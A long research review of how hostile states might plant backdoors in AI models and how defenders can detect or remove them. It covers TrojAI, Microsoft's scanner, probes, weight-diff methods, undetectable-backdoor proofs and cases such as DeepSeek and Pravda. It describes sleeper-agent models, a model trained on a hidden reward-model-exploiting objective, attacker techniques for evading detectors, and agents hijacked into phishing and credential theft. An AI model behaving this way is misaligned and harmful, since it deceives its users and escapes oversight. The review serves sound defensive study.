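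After clean fine-tuning, the same collection of backdoors still worked 65 to 69% of the time on average. After fine-tuning on ordinary prompts with the known trigger added, they still worked about 29% of the time, so knowing the trigger helps a great deal but does not make every method reliable.

| Method | Models | Triggered behaviour before | Triggered behaviour after | What the defender needs |
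|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent adversarial training (Sheshadri and colleagues) | Five models under 10 billion parameters | Safety scores only | Higher safety scores; no rate given | A rough idea of the bad response |
| Locphylax (Lin and colleagues) | Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B | 96%, 95%, 99% | 5.9%, 2.9%, 4.4% | Clean data; no knowledge of the backdoor |
| Planting and unlearning (Huang and colleagues) | Qwen3-8B | About 100% | Below 5% in 35 of 40 results | Training data for a known backdoor; no knowledge of the original |
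| BackFlush (Rachapudi and colleagues) | Mistral, Llama and Qwen models | 94%, 93%, 99% | 1.0%, 0.8%, 0.7% | Clean data, and a clean model for the detection step; no knowledge of the backdoor |
| NEEDLE (Kim and colleagues) | Gemma-3-4B, Qwen3-4B | 99.5%, 99.1% | 1.7%, 5.0% | The trigger |

Each group chose its own backdoors and tests, so the rows are not a ranking. Most of the triggers were words, phrases or other features that a researcher could insert at will, and most of the bad responses were easy to recognise. A secret loyalty may have neither a single trigger nor a fixed response, so these results are weak evidence about whether any of the methods would remove one.

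### What a developer may infer from good behaviour

If a model behaves well in every test after safety training, a developer can reasonably conclude that it will usually behave well on similar inputs. The tests would probably have exposed a crude implant that affects most answers, but they reveal very little about a backdoor whose trigger they did not include.

Bayes' rule shows why. The odds that the model contains a backdoor after it passes the tests are

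odds after = odds before × P(pass | backdoor) / P(pass | clean)

A model with a good backdoor almost always passes tests that don't include the trigger. Zhan and colleagues' backdoored agents never issued the malicious command in 100 tests without the trigger, at any stage of reinforcement learning the researchers checked. A developer might think there is a 1% chance that a model has a backdoor. If a backdoored model would pass the tests 99% of the time and a clean one always would, passing would lower that estimate only to about 0.99%.

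The safety training may have lowered the risk more than the tests did, because it might have weakened an existing backdoor. The developer could assume some reduction in risk, but has no good way to estimate how much. Clean fine-tuning almost erased one of the backdoors in Mistral-7B and had no effect on another. A developer who knew neither trigger would have seen a well-behaved model in both cases.

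A developer who knows the trigger can check much more reliably whether training removed the backdoor. If 300 varied prompts containing the trigger produce no bad response, the rate of bad responses on similar prompts is probably below 1%, since a rate of 1% would produce at least one failure in about 95% of such tests. The test covers only the trigger that the developer found. An attacker may have planted others, and removing one does not always remove the rest.

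If someone added a backdoor to a model after its developer saved a clean copy, restoring that copy is safer than trying to train the backdoor away. If the backdoor came from poisoned pretraining data, every usable saved version may contain it. The developer must then either use a removal method that might leave part of the backdoor in place or pay to train a new model.

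## Can testers find a backdoor before it is used?

Testers normally check an AI model by giving it varied tasks and reading the results, which works for faults that appear often. This method finds a backdoor only if a tester happens on the trigger, and there are far too many possible inputs to try them all. One small language model has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, which allows about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ sequences of three tokens. Trying a thousand sequences a second would take nearly 3,800 years. A trigger may also be longer, or it may be a date, a topic or the customer's identity rather than a specific phrase.

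Even a tester who finds the trigger by chance may mistake the backdoor's effect, such as a subtle flaw in a program or a slant in a summary, for an ordinary error. Researchers have therefore tried to detect backdoors by looking for their side effects in a model. They have had successes, though almost entirely with backdoors that they or their colleagues planted, in models much smaller than the leading ones.

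### The TrojAI programme

IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, spent several years testing such methods in a programme called TrojAI, which used the word "trojan" for a backdoor. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes a series of contests that began in 2020. Government and university test teams trained 19,264 models and put backdoors in about half of them. The models ranged from tiny game-playing networks to language models with 9 billion parameters. Contractors wrote software to tell the compromised models from the clean ones.

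The contractors received practice models for each round, but the US standards institute NIST kept the test models hidden. It ran the contractors' software on machines with no internet connection, so the contractors could not examine the test models by hand. The software received each model but not its training data, much as a government would if it bought a model from an outside supplier. The test teams also tried to make every model accurate and hard to fool, because a detector might otherwise flag models that were badly trained rather than backdoored.

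The programme scored the detectors mainly by AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.

### Looking for anomalies in the weights

Some of the contractors' software examined the weights without running the model. This can work well on an image classifier, a model that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes. If a backdoor sends any picture containing the trigger to one class, that class often has unusually large weights in the model's last layer. One team added up the last-layer weights for each class and applied a standard test for a single outlier:

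*Q* = (largest total − second largest) / (largest total − smallest)

If four classes had totals of 10, 11, 12 and 30, *Q* would be 18/20, or 0.9, and the fourth class would look suspicious. With totals of 10, 11, 12 and 13, *Q* would be only about 0.33.

Other teams trained a second program on many clean and backdoored models to tell the two apart. It can check a new model very quickly, but somebody first has to build a varied collection of examples, and a rival's backdoor might not resemble any in the collection.

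### Working backwards to the trigger

Trigger inversion, the programme's other main method, searches for an input that makes the model misbehave. For an image classifier, the software takes ordinary pictures *x* and looks for a small change *m* that sends them all to a chosen class *t*:

minimise over *m*:  Σ *L*( *f*(*x* + *m*), *t* ) + *λ*|*m*|

Here *f* is the model, *L* is a number that falls as the model becomes more confident in class *t*, and *λ* sets the penalty for a large change. A big enough change will make any model choose class *t*, but a backdoored model may need only a suspiciously small one. The software repeats the search for each class. This takes far more computing than reading the weights, but it gives the tester a candidate trigger to try out.

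The table gives the best AUC that Reese and colleagues report for trigger inversion and for one simple method of reading weights. A dash means they give no comparable figure.

| Type of model | Round | Reading weights | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text summaries | January 2022 | – | 0.92 |
| Finding objects in pictures | August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Recognising street signs | September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
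| Finding objects in pictures | February 2023 | 0.56 | 0.93 |
| Answering questions about a text | August 2023 | 0.97 | – |
| Playing a navigation game | August 2023 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Spotting malicious Android apps | November 2023 | – | 0.99 |
| Spotting hackers' network traffic | February 2024 | – | 0.71 |
| Large language models | April 2024 | – | 1.00 |

Most of these scores are high, but the teams had tuned their detectors to each round, which a ministry checking a foreign model could not do. When NIST ran detectors from one image round on models from another, many did poorly, although one team's detectors carried over better with each new round. Detection by reading weights also fell from very good to little better than guessing between two rounds of the same task, six months apart.

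### Clean models that look guilty

A model can acquire something like a backdoor by accident. If nearly all the cows in its training pictures stand on grass, it may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts "natural" trojans. In their military example, a model that sorts aerial photographs may associate playing fields with schools, because few of the military bases it trained on had them. An enemy that worked this out could build a football pitch on a base to disguise it.

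One test team checked whether such accidents, called natural trojans, explained the detectors' false alarms. It searched street-sign models for small patches that would make them misread a sign. Planted triggers worked almost every time, while no accidental patch of the same kind worked more than 80% of the time. The team concluded that natural trojans had probably not distorted the scores in that round.

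False alarms were a problem throughout the programme. In some rounds, the clean models that detectors flagged most often had received more training against hostile inputs than other clean models, so training meant to make a model safer may have made it look more suspicious. If a ministry's scanner flags a model, the ministry can't assume that anyone tampered with it, but it may still need to fix the model, since an enemy can also exploit an accidental weakness.

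### Why language models are harder

Only 194 of the 19,264 models, about 1%, were large language models. Detectors from four teams achieved a perfect AUC in the April 2024 round, but on only 12 test models. Their scores therefore don't necessarily contradict the report's summary, which calls language models "a security crisis" and says they make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible".

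One of the scanners with a perfect score, BAIT, searches for the attacker's intended reply instead of the trigger. A model trained to produce a fixed sentence tends to finish it when given the first word, even without the trigger. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first word and checks whether the model then assigns unusually high probability to everything that follows. This takes tens of thousands of attempts instead of trillions. But BAIT looks for a fixed reply, and an attacker who wants slanted advice or varied flaws in code would not use one.

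If half of the 12 models had backdoors, the chance of ranking them perfectly by luck would be 1 in 924, so the scanners clearly detected something. But the 12 models were too few and too similar to show how well the scanners would work on other models. Another test team tried the four detectors on language models whose backdoors worked less than 95% of the time, and the worst detector did about as well as guessing. But in a question-answering round, less reliable backdoors were almost as easy to detect as reliable ones.

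The summary's verdict is reasonable for frontier models, which the programme did not test, and for triggers that depend on an idea or on the course of a conversation, but it is too sweeping as a description of the programme's own results. Reese and colleagues also call removing a backdoor without harming the model "an unsolved scientific problem", and say that a defender can't be certain a repaired model is clean. This fits the mixed results other researchers have had with removal methods.

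### Microsoft's scanner

In February 2026 Microsoft published a scanner that needs neither practice models nor knowledge of the backdoor. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues found in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) that backdoored models memorise their poisoned examples especially well, and they use this to extract the trigger from a model.

The scanner starts by giving the model the formatting marker that normally comes before a user's message, but no message. The model often responds with text resembling its training examples, including poisoned ones. The scanner does this with 510 different settings and collects the fragments of text that recur. It then puts each fragment *x* in front of a few ordinary questions and calculates

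score(*x*) = *γA* + *δH* + *ζD*

*A* measures how strongly the fragment influences the way the model processes the question, *H* measures how uncertain the model's output is, and *D* measures how likely its usual answer remains. The constants *γ*, *δ* and *ζ* set their weights. All three measures tend to fall when the fragment contains the trigger, because the model largely ignores the question and becomes more certain of a different answer. The scanner keeps the ten fragments with the lowest scores and tests whether any of them changes the model's behaviour.

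Bullwinkel and colleagues tried this on 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed hostile sentence, and detected 36 of them (88%). They also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code when triggered. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flagged 21% of clean models would still pass all 13 about 5% of the time. In a library of 2.5 million models, even a 1% false positive rate could mean about 25,000 false alarms.

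Part of a trigger was often enough to activate the backdoor, and in the smallest model a single token from it worked about half the time. A tester therefore doesn't have to recover the whole phrase. But Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker could train a model to ignore inexact triggers, as adversarial training did by accident in Anthropic's sleeper-agent experiment.

Microsoft says the scanner works best on backdoors that produce a fixed reply, may miss other kinds, and should be one defence among several. Bullwinkel and colleagues assume the attacker fine-tuned the model on poisoned examples. Their results don't show whether the scanner would find a backdoor that entered through a few hundred web pages early in pretraining. The model may have memorised those pages less well than it would fine-tuning examples.

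The researchers also ran BAIT on some of their own models. It detected 77% of the backdoored Llama models and 43% of those built on a small Qwen model, compared with 83% and 67% for Microsoft's scanner. Microsoft made the test models, so the comparison may favour its scanner. Even so, BAIT did not repeat its perfect TrojAI score on models from another laboratory.

### Recognising a trigger among false leads

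In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested a more modest kind of search on a much larger collection of models. They built about 800 backdoored models from six originals with 1 to 70 billion parameters. When triggered, some complied with harmful requests, and others labelled dangerous messages safe, turned negative in tone or disparaged a particular person. The tester has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data or clean version of the model for comparison.

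The simplest method did best. It added each of about 24,000 candidate tokens to about 150 test prompts, making around 3.6 million prompts in all, and ranked the candidates by how often they produced the bad behaviour. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 settings and in the top three in 17.

Those figures show only that a tester can often recognise a trigger, not that the tester would find it, because Hughes and colleagues had put the real trigger on the list of candidates. Listing every candidate also becomes unmanageable for longer phrases, since 24,000 tokens make 576 million ordered pairs. The researchers also used automated searches that build up a trigger step by step. These found other strings that made the models misbehave, but never the real trigger.

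False leads were common even with the list. In one Qwen model that classified messages as safe or dangerous, 97% of random candidates changed the answer, so the real trigger's first-place ranking did not set it apart. In another setting, the real trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues could discard many false leads by measuring how each candidate changed the link between the model's weights and the behaviour, because real triggers tended to weaken that link more. They also suggest that a model that misbehaves on so many random strings is itself suspicious. That is a fair reason to reject a model but poor evidence of sabotage, since careless training can cause the same misbehaviour.

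The backdoor aimed at a particular person took effect whenever the conversation turned to that person, with no trigger phrase, so a tester who didn't already suspect the target would have no reason to look there. Another backdoor, trained on various ways of referring to one American politician, also responded to the names of other politicians. A tester who doesn't know the exact idea that triggers a backdoor might therefore still find it by trying related ones.

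### Probing internal activity

Another approach is to examine a model's activations while it works on a prompt. In April 2024 Anthropic's researchers tried this on the backdoored models from their sleeper-agent experiment. They gave a model pairs of short texts that differed in one respect, for example whether an assistant answered yes or no when asked if it was doing something dangerous. The average difference between the two sets of activations gave them a direction *w*. For any new prompt with activations *a*, the probe's score was

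*s* = *w* · *a*

A high score meant that the activations were closer to the "dangerous" side. The probes distinguished prompts that set off the backdoor from ordinary prompts with an AUC above 0.99, although the researchers had built the probes without using the trigger.

This result was striking, but the probe can react only when the trigger is in the prompt. Bullwinkel and colleagues also object that a tester is unlikely to have prompts that activate the backdoor. A probe may therefore be more useful for monitoring a system in use than for inspecting it beforehand. Anthropic's researchers also noted that the activations might be so easy to separate because of how they had made the models, in which case deception that arose naturally or was better hidden could look different.

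TrojAI's researchers found that how well probes detected a backdoor depended on how it was inserted. They trained the probes on language models from the April 2024 round, using text with and without the triggers. The probes' best AUC averaged 0.998 when the poisoned examples placed the attacker's reply immediately after the trigger, and 0.865 when the reply came at a random later point.

### Comparing a model with its earlier version

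A tester who has a trusted earlier version of a model can check what has changed since. This suits a common arrangement in government, where a contractor fine-tunes a public model for a particular job. Two papers from 2026 show that the change in the weights can point directly to the backdoor, and they also show how an attacker can prevent this.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, calculates how strongly the changes in a model's early layers act on each token in its vocabulary. The raw numbers are nearly useless, because even two clean fine-tunes of the same model tend to emphasise the same tokens. Khilar therefore fine-tunes about five clean copies and compares the suspect with them:

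*z* = (suspect's score for the token − average clean score) / standard deviation of the clean scores

The method discards punctuation and short fragments, and the remaining token with the highest *z* is the best guess at part of the trigger. For all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, that token was part of the trigger. The method never runs the suspect model, so the test cannot set off the backdoor.

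Both models had fewer than 400 million parameters, and the task was artificial. Model size may be a serious obstacle, because in earlier work that Khilar cites, the AUC of a detector that read adapter weights fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion. Khilar also showed that an attacker who knew what the new method measured could train the model to keep that measurement low, and the backdoor still worked every time. Restoring all the weights the method had examined to their original values left the backdoor working 97% of the time, so finding the trigger in those weights does not mean that repairing them will remove the backdoor.

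*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compares several such methods on a model with 4 billion parameters. Each method compares weights, activations on ordinary text, or next-word probabilities. The researchers converted each result into a ranked list of tokens and checked how high a word describing the backdoor's behaviour ranked. The best method, which compares weights, placed such a word in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings.

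An attacker could hide a backdoor from methods that compare activations or outputs by training the model to behave like the original on ordinary text. Comparing weights still worked against this evasion. It failed when the attacker made other changes to the training or changed the layout of the weights, but comparing activations or outputs still worked in those cases. No method withstood both evasions, so a tester could use one of each type, though the researchers did not show that this would stop an attacker who prepared for both.

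The researchers also trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. One of their methods ranked the trigger just as high in these harmless models as in the backdoored ones. A high rank can therefore mean only that the model has learned to recognize a phrase, so a tester must still check what the phrase does. Because the researchers chose the target word in advance, their score measures how good a clue each method gives, not how often it would catch a backdoor in practice.

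### Audits by a team of people

A real investigation would combine several methods and have people follow up the clues. Anthropic published a test of this approach in March 2025. One group trained a language model with a hidden objective, which was to add features to its answers that the automated scoring programs used in training supposedly overrated, such as chocolate in recipes where it did not belong. Four other teams, who did not know the objective, had three days to discover it.

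| Teams | Access | Found the objective? |
|---|---|---|
| Three teams | Conversation with the model, its weights and its training data | Yes |
| One team | Conversation with the model only | No |

The successful teams questioned the model, searched its training data and used software that breaks activations down into recognisable features. The fourth team had neither the weights nor the data, so the result doesn't show which mattered more. The data probably helped a great deal, because some of the training documents described the supposed flaws in the scoring programs.

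This was in some ways easier than looking for a foreign backdoor, because the teams knew something was wrong with the model and the objective affected many ordinary answers without a rare trigger. A foreign service would also be unlikely to leave a description of its aims in the training data. Even so, conversation alone was not enough to find the objective. Lamerton and Roger similarly found that auditors who saw only a model's answers could miss narrow secret loyalties.

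### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better tools will not necessarily let testers find every backdoor. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that some backdoors cannot be detected by any efficient test, meaning one that finishes in a practical amount of time even when the problem is large.

The first theorem in "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" concerns a tester who can only give the model inputs and see its outputs. In theory, an attacker can give any classifier a backdoor that responds only to inputs carrying a valid digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. To find such an input, the tester would have to forge a signature, which cryptographers believe no practical computer can do. Someone who could read the model's weights might still notice the part that checks signatures.

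The second theorem covers a tester who has all the weights, but it applies only to certain simple two-layer networks. Training for these networks starts from random numbers. The attacker substitutes numbers that look random but contain a hidden pattern, and telling the two apart would require solving a mathematical problem that experts believe is infeasible to solve. The proof depends on this unproven belief. Khilar describes later work that extends the idea to larger image models and, for another class of networks, to testers with unlimited computing power.

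All these results assume that the attacker constructs the weights. An attacker who can only poison the training data has less control, because the model has to learn the backdoor from examples. Khilar cites Kaneko's argument that a trigger too complex for testers to work out would also be too complex for a model to learn from examples. If that is right, the theorems are more worrying for a state that downloads a rival's finished model than for one that trains its own model on text the rival has tampered with. No published work has shown that today's large language models can carry a backdoor with the same guarantee.

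In 2024 Goldwasser and another group of colleagues showed that a user can sometimes neutralise a backdoor without finding it. The idea is easiest to see when the correct answers follow a simple linear rule *g*, for which

*g*(*x*) = *g*(*x* + *r*) − *g*(*r*)

To get an answer for *x* without giving *x* to the model, the user picks a random *r*, queries the model on *x* + *r* and on *r*, and subtracts the second answer from the first. A trigger hidden in *x* has no effect, because the model never receives *x*. If the model is wrong on a fraction *ε* of random inputs, the chance that either answer is wrong is at most 2*ε*. With *ε* at 1%, the result is right at least 98% of the time. The user can make errors rarer by repeating the process and taking the most common result.

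The method works even if the backdoor is undetectable, and the user doesn't need the weights. But the true answers must follow a known type of mathematical rule, and the proofs cover only a few types, such as linear and polynomial rules. Nobody knows such a rule for intelligence analysis or programming. An analyst asking about Taiwan, for example, has no known way to randomize the question and then recover the right answer. Reese and colleagues cite Goldwasser's work as evidence that repair may be practical where detection is not, but this has not been shown for language models.

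### What access testers need

The methods that have worked best require more access to a model than an ordinary user has, and governments often have less access than the researchers who tested these methods.

| Method | What the tester needs | Would a state have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary testing | Use of the model | Yes |
| Looking for anomalies in weights | The weights and many similar models, clean and backdoored | The weights of its own or downloaded models; it would have to build the examples |
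| Microsoft's scanner | The model's files | For its own or downloaded models |
| Ranking possible triggers | The bad behaviour to look for and a list that includes the trigger; the weights to discard false leads | Only if it guesses well |
| Probing | The activations and, before deployment, prompts that set off the backdoor | The activations of models it runs; rarely the prompts |
| Comparing versions | The weights of the suspect and of a trusted original | If a contractor changed a model that the state already trusts |
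| Full audit | The weights, the training data and skilled staff | For its own models, or with the developer's help |

A defence ministry that rents a commercial model usually has only the first kind of access. The developer holds the weights and the training data, so it would have to run the other tests itself or give government staff access to them. An inspection by the developer may catch an outsider's tampering, but it gives little protection if a senior executive ordered the backdoor.

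A ministry that downloads a Chinese open-weight model can scan the weights as often as it likes, but it lacks the training data and, if it distrusts the original developer, has no earlier version that it trusts. The leading open-weight models are also many times larger than the 14-billion-parameter models on which Microsoft tested its scanner. The state is best placed to find a backdoor when a domestic contractor has fine-tuned a model that the state trusts, because it can compare the original with the fine-tuned version and demand the contractor's training data.

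## Has any state been shown to do this?

Nobody has publicly confirmed that a state planted a backdoor in another state's AI model. States have secretly rigged other equipment, in one case for nearly half a century, and researchers have built many of the parts that an attack on AI would need. A few reports about released models look like attacks at first sight.

### Four grades of evidence

Matsuoka reviewed published work up to 5 August 2026 and graded evidence of attacks on four levels.

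| Level | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory demonstration | Researchers build the attack themselves and measure it | Anthropic's sleeper-agent models |
| Weakness in a released system | A real product behaves insecurely, without proof of malice | EchoLeak, a flaw that let a crafted email extract company documents through Microsoft's Copilot |
| Confirmed incident | A real malicious file, or a real compromise outside the laboratory | A destructive instruction in an official release of Amazon's coding assistant |
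| Conjecture | Someone asserts a motive or ability without an observation that others can check | A prediction that states will poison each other's data |

In Articles of War's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026), the legal scholar Samuel White argues that data poisoning appeals to states because they can do it long before any fighting, when the law of armed conflict does not yet apply. He writes that it "will continue to occur both in peace and in war", which implies that it already happens, but he names no incident. His claim may be sensible, but it is conjecture, as are China's suspicions about Nvidia's H20 chip.

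Good evidence for every step of an attack does not show that anyone has carried out the whole attack, because the steps may have worked on different models, for different attackers, under conditions that never occur together. Matsuoka makes it a formal rule that confirmed incidents, each covering a different part of an attack, do not count together as a confirmed case of the whole attack.

Suppose an attack needs six steps, and separate experiments find that each works 80% of the time. If the steps were independent, all six would work about 26% of the time (0.8⁶). But if nobody knows how the steps affect one another, the experiments establish only that

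max(0, 6 × 0.8 − 5) ≤ P(all six) ≤ 0.8

The left side is zero, so the true figure could be anywhere from 0% to 80%. One step can interfere with another. Zhan and colleagues' backdoor, for example, made their largest model so bad at coding that a buyer would probably have rejected it.

Matsuoka found no publicly documented case of a dormant implant leading to widespread damage, and no forensic confirmation of a learned backdoor in the weights of any released model. Matsuoka describes these as limits of the review, "not universal absence claims". The finding about weights matters more here because it also covers backdoors that only slant a model's answers.

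No confirmed case has become public in the four months since. In the autumn of 2026, researchers at Microsoft edited a model's neurons and researchers at Eclypsium altered a model's forecast about Taiwan, but both were demonstrations.

Real attacks have targeted the software around AI models. In July 2025 an attacker used a poorly restricted access token to insert an instruction into Amazon's Q Developer extension for the AI agent to delete local files and cloud resources. Amazon distributed the instruction in an official release, and only a syntax error stopped it from running. The next month, malware in Nx, a popular set of programming tools, tried to use AI assistants already installed on victims' computers to search for sensitive files. Researchers who examined 98,380 public add-ons for AI agents confirmed that 157 were malicious, about 0.16%, and traced more than half of those to one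 actor impersonating known brands. None of these attacks changed a model's weights, and Matsuoka attributes none of them to a state.

### Crypto AG

States have rigged equipment and sold it to other governments. More than 120 countries bought cipher machines from Crypto AG, a Swiss company, to protect the messages of their diplomats, soldiers and spies. *The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020) revealed that from 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly owned the company. The two agencies weakened the machines' encryption so that they could read the messages they intercepted. At times, about 40% of the foreign government messages that American codebreakers decoded came from Crypto's machines.

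*How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?* (Nehring, 2020) dates the BND's departure to 1993. The CIA bought the BND's share and continued the operation until 2018, 48 years after it began.

Many customers trusted the company because it was Swiss. The Soviet Union and China suspected its Western ties and never bought from it, but other governments remained customers despite their suspicions. In 1982 Argentina became convinced that Crypto's machines had exposed Argentine messages to Britain during the Falklands War. Crypto sent Kjell-Ove Widman, a mathematician who secretly worked with the two agencies. He blamed an outdated speech scrambler and told the Argentines that their main machine was unbreakable, and they kept buying.

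Iran also remained one of the company's most loyal customers despite recurring rumours, according to the Crypto Museum, a website on the history of cipher machines. American spies could read 80 to 90% of Iran's messages.

Some of Crypto's own engineers came closer to the truth because they could test the designs. Miller reports that one, Peter Frutiger, apparently fixed the weakness in Syria's machines on visits to Damascus. The company fired him in 1977 after the US National Security Agency (NSA) complained that it could no longer read Syrian messages. Another engineer, Mengia Caflisch, designed an algorithm so strong that the NSA feared it would be unable to read messages encrypted with it. The factory had put the algorithm into 50 machines before executives noticed, and the company sold those machines to banks to keep them from governments.

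The agencies responded by disguising the flaws better. They wanted weaknesses that passed the usual statistical tests and that, if anyone found them, could be "easily masked as implementation or human errors".

In 1992 Iran arrested a Crypto salesman, Hans Bühler, who knew nothing about the arrangement, and held him for almost a year. *The Baltimore Sun* published a long account of the rigged machines in 1995, yet the operation lasted another 23 years. The public got proof of the ownership only in February 2020, when *The Washington Post* and its broadcasting partners reported on a leaked CIA history and a parallel German account. People and documents revealed the secret, and no customer had publicly proved it by examining a machine.

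A government that bought AI from a company secretly controlled by a rival would be in much the same position as Crypto's customers. The comparison is weaker for an outsider who poisons web pages, because the CIA and BND controlled the company. They approved the designs, chose the sales targets and could send a trusted expert when a customer complained.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was malicious software that damaged gas centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment plant. It made the centrifuges spin too fast or too slowly while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Parts of it carried valid digital signatures, made with keys stolen from two Taiwanese companies.

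An early version of Stuxnet, which interfered with valves, was in circulation by November 2007. Stuxnet went undetected for at least two and a half years, until a Belarusian security company found it in June 2010 while investigating why an Iranian customer's computers kept restarting. Other specialists worked out its target that autumn.

The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that Iran replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Natanz in late 2009 or early 2010. Iran's president admitted in November 2010 that software had caused problems in a limited number of them. Neither the United States nor Israel has officially accepted responsibility for Stuxnet, but David Sanger of *The New York Times*, citing unnamed officials, described it in 2012 as their joint operation.

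Sanger's sources said the attackers wanted Iran's engineers to blame faulty parts or their own incompetence. The Iranians reportedly dismissed staff and shut down whole groups of 164 centrifuges to look for sabotage. They came to distrust their instruments so much that they posted people inside the plant to radio back what they saw.

This is the best public evidence that tampering made a state doubt its own equipment, but it comes from officials on the attackers' side, who had reason to make the operation sound clever. Iran's centrifuges also broke down often without sabotage, so its engineers would have had some doubts anyway. The doubts did not stop the programme, and Iran's stock of enriched uranium kept growing through 2010.

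Both operations involved the United States, and Russia's SolarWinds operation shows that US rivals also tamper with trusted products. These cases are good evidence that states have the will and patience to do so, but they do not show that any state has done it to an AI model.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network comes closest to a visible attempt to influence AI models through their training data. It consists of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites that republish Russian propaganda in many languages. The sites publish millions of articles a year but attract few readers, which led some researchers to suspect that the articles are partly intended for AI systems.

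The articles do get into training data. *The AI disinformation gap the Pentagon may be missing*, an opinion article by the analyst Mark Ginsberg in Breaking Defense, describes an audit by the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. The auditors found the network's content in Common Crawl, a public web archive that many AI developers use, and a major open-weight model reproduced some of it almost word for word when prompted.

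Tests have produced conflicting results on whether chatbots pass the propaganda on to users. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It asked each chatbot about each claim in three ways: neutrally, then with a leading question, then as someone who wanted to produce propaganda. The chatbots repeated the false claim in about a third of the 450 answers.

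That August, researchers reported in Harvard's *Misinformation Review* that only 5% of answers from the four chatbots they tested repeated disinformation. They found that 8% of answers referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites, and most of those warned that the source was disputed. The researchers thought that chatbots referred to such sites mainly when reliable outlets had published little on a subject.

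NewsGuard chose claims it knew the network had promoted, and some of its questions invited a false answer. Its figure therefore better reflects how chatbots respond to such questions than what an ordinary user sees. Some chatbots also linked to the network's articles, which suggests that the chatbots found the articles through a live web search rather than in their training data.

Ginsberg warns that 250 malicious documents can compromise a large model, but that figure comes from an experiment that planted only simple behaviours in fairly small models. He points out, more persuasively, that Israeli limits on reporters in Gaza and American pressure on satellite companies also shape what models learn, which makes it hard to treat every state-influenced text in a training set as an attack. The Pravda network may well be a deliberate attempt to influence AI, but so far it has produced a visible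 slant rather than a hidden backdoor.

### DeepSeek's insecure code

In November 2025 CrowdStrike reported behaviour that looks much more like a backdoor. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes tests in which researchers gave DeepSeek-R1 50 coding tasks and varied an irrelevant phrase about who the code was for. They ran each task five times with each of 121 versions of the phrase, including none at all, for 30,250 prompts per model. Another AI model judged how secure the code was. A human scored 85 of the answers as a check, and the AI judge identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

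R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt had no added phrase, and 27.2% of the time when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. The difference is 8.2 percentage points, or 43% of the original rate, which CrowdStrike calls an increase of almost 50%.

R1 gave 250 answers for each phrase, so about 68 programs were vulnerable with the Tibet phrase, where 48 would have been normal. If the answers were independent, chance would produce a gap that large between two sets of 250 about 3% of the time. With 120 phrases, chance alone could produce three or four such gaps, so the Tibet result is weak evidence by itself. The wider pattern is harder to dismiss, because R1's code was also significantly less secure when the prompt mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China.

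R1 also refused 45% of coding requests for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always complied. It often wrote a detailed plan for the program in its reasoning before refusing. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded model without DeepSeek's servers or filters, so the behaviour must come from the weights.

A fairly convincing innocent explanation is that DeepSeek may have trained R1 to follow Chinese rules requiring AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". That training could have taught the model to associate certain groups with bad things in general, and the association might carry over into careless code. A similar spillover, from code to general behavior, occurred in the version of GPT-4.1 that turned malicious after training on insecure code. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained R1 to write insecure code.

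The numbers support that view. A spy who wanted to break into Tibetan organisations would gain little from raising the rate of flaws from 19% to 27%, especially without knowing which flaws the model would write. Backdoors planted deliberately in experiments have often worked more than 90% of the time. Crypto AG is a reason not to rule out sabotage completely, because its secret owners designed flaws to look like mistakes. DeepSeek's training records might settle the question, and so might training two similar models, one with the political material and one without.

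### American tests of Chinese models

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has tested several Chinese models. In September 2025 it reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in material they read. With a common jailbreak, the DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

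Matsuoka gives more detailed results, including for gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The table shows how often agents attempted each action in the tests, including attempts that their tools blocked.

| Action attempted | DeepSeek R1-0528 | GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, average | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending out login details | 37% | 4% | 27% |
| Sending phishing emails | 48% | 3% | 48% |
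| Downloading or running malware | 49% | 4% | 28% |

OpenAI's open-weight model was far closer to DeepSeek's than to the leading commercial models in how easily it was tricked, and it sent phishing emails just as often as DeepSeek's. That result does not suggest that OpenAI sabotaged its own model, and the DeepSeek figures are no stronger as evidence of sabotage. They measure how easily a stranger can trick the model, which a buyer needs to know, but they do not explain why the model is easy to trick.

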